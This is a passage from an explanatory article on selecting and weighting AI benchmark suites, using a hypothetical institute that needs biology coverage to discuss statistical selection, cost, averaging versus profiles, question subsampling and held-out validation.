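Even the unweighted result depends on how many coding benchmarks the pool happens to contain. With two instead of three, the gain from coding would be 0.6 and biology would come second. Publishing another coding benchmark can therefore push biology out of a two-test suite, because there is more coding to predict. A statistical selection reflects the imbalance of its pool, and the pools are far from balanced. The BenchPress matrix, for instance, has many mathematics and coding benchmarks but none devoted to biology.

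The entropy criterion would select biology second here, because mathematics scores predict biology scores worst. Smola considers this preference a flaw, since results on an unusual benchmark help little in predicting the others, and he is right if the aim is to predict the average benchmark in the pool. But the biology benchmark is the right choice for someone who needs to know about biology. The criterion would favor an unusual test of crossword puzzles just as strongly, so it can't replace a list of required domains.

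A simple remedy is to put the required benchmarks in the set before the program starts. Smola notes that facility location keeps its useful mathematical properties when some benchmarks are mandatory. In the example, the institute would begin with biology, and the program would then add mathematics. This pair has a value of 5.6, compared with 5.7 for mathematics and coding. Requiring biology therefore only slightly reduces how well the set predicts the pool as a whole, while biology's own credit rises from 0.3 to 1.

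The institute has to choose benchmarks from every domain it cares about. When Smola left out a group of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, the chosen set predicted scores on that group no better than a random set did.

Accounting for cost can cause the same problem as an unbalanced pool. Tests differ greatly in cost, so one version of the method divides each test's gain by its cost. On MMLU, with a budget of 1% of the questions, this raised *R*² from 0.373 to 0.836. But biology tests that take a model several hours per study would look like poor value on this measure. The institute should reserve money for the required tests and use the program to decide how to spend the rest.

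### Choose weights or report a profile

Many suites combine their results into a single score, which requires a weight for each benchmark. A plain average is also a choice of weights, because it counts every benchmark equally. In the pool of seven, it would give mathematics and coding together 86% of the total weight and biology 14%, whereas weighting the three domains equally would give each a third.

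In the invented score table from the start, Model 3 beats Model 2 on mathematics, coding and the biology exam, but Model 2 is 15 points ahead on laboratory protocols. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, Model 3 has the higher average unless protocols get more than about 53% of the weight. An institute that mainly wants help with failed experiments could reasonably give protocols more weight than that. The right weight depends on what the biologists will do with the model, so no statistical method can supply it.

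A varied suite makes the overall ranking of models less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) examined seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a suite disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

In the invented table, for example, Model 3 leads Model 2 by 50 to 47.5 on the average of mathematics and protocols. If the designer of the mathematics test doubles its length by adding easy problems that every model solves, Model 2's mathematics score rises from 40 to 70 and Model 3's from 60 to 80. Their order on mathematics and all the correlations stay the same, but Model 2 now leads overall by 62.5 to 60.

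Averaging ranks instead of scores would prevent this, but the order of two models could then depend on a third that the institute may not intend to buy. Models 2 and 3 tie on average rank because each beats the other on one of these two tests. If a new model scores between them only on mathematics, Model 2 drops a place on that test and Model 3 moves ahead overall. If the new model scores between them only on protocols, Model 2 moves ahead.

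In a suite of only mathematics and coding, none of these changes could put Model 2 ahead, because Model 3 leads on both tests. This stability is a poor reason to prefer the narrow suite, because it comes from leaving out the test on which the models rank differently.

A profile, which reports a separate score for each domain, avoids most of the problems with averaging. Islam and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 performed similarly on questions about recommender systems but differed considerably on online and sequential learning. An average over all of machine learning would partly hide this contrast. The institute could set a minimum score for each required domain and then choose the cheapest model that meets them all, without calculating an average. It should compare models only within a domain, since the questions in different domains differ in difficulty.

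A profile also needs more questions. If the institute divides 200 questions among ten domains, each domain score has a sampling error of about 11 points, compared with 3.5 for the whole set. An 11-point error is too large to separate leading models. The institute would need 2,000 questions to measure each domain as precisely as the original set measured overall performance.

Running a broad suite of benchmarks can be expensive. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 figure of more than 500 GPU hours to run one model on HELM, and note that models which reason at length before answering add to such costs. To reduce the cost, they remove questions instead of whole benchmarks. Their method picks the questions that together activate the most internal units in a model, on the assumption that different units serve different abilities. Rankings of models on 5% of the questions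 had an average Kendall's τ above 0.9 with rankings on the full tests, so about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on four common benchmarks and 17 models. Some of the models were much stronger than others, so the method may do worse with a shortlist of models of similar strength. Their work still suggests that an institute short of money should shorten the tests in well-covered domains before dropping a required domain, because dropping one would leave it with no direct evidence there.

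### Keep one benchmark aside and repeat the selection

The institute should hold out at least one benchmark from a required domain, run it on the candidate models, and compare the actual scores with those predicted from the chosen suite. It should also check whether these predictions have smaller errors than guessing the average score. In the invented table, predicting protocols scores from mathematics scores gives an average error of 7 points, while guessing the average gives 10. Mathematics scores help predict protocols scores, but not accurately enough to justify leaving out a protocols test.

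The withheld benchmark has to be one that no step of the procedure has used. ADeLe's predictions were least accurate when Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks. On the BenchPress matrix, the estimate based on the selection's own correlations was far too optimistic. If the predictions fail, the institute should add the withheld benchmark to the suite and find another one for the next check.

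A selection that passes a check also goes out of date eventually, and Smola says nobody yet knows how quickly. He chose benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of models released later. With five benchmarks, facility location was the best method on two matrices and close to the best on a third. But the predictions were usually less accurate for a family of related models not used in the selection.

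The institute should therefore repeat the procedure not only on a fixed date but also when a new family of models enters the shortlist, or when a developer announces special training in one of the required domains. Each time, it should run the full set of tests on at least a few models, since the short suite can't reveal a change in the correlations used to choose it. Smola also recommends periodic full evaluations because developers may tune their models to a small, well-known set of tests. The institute can make that harder by changing the withheld benchmark every time and not announcing which one it will use next.
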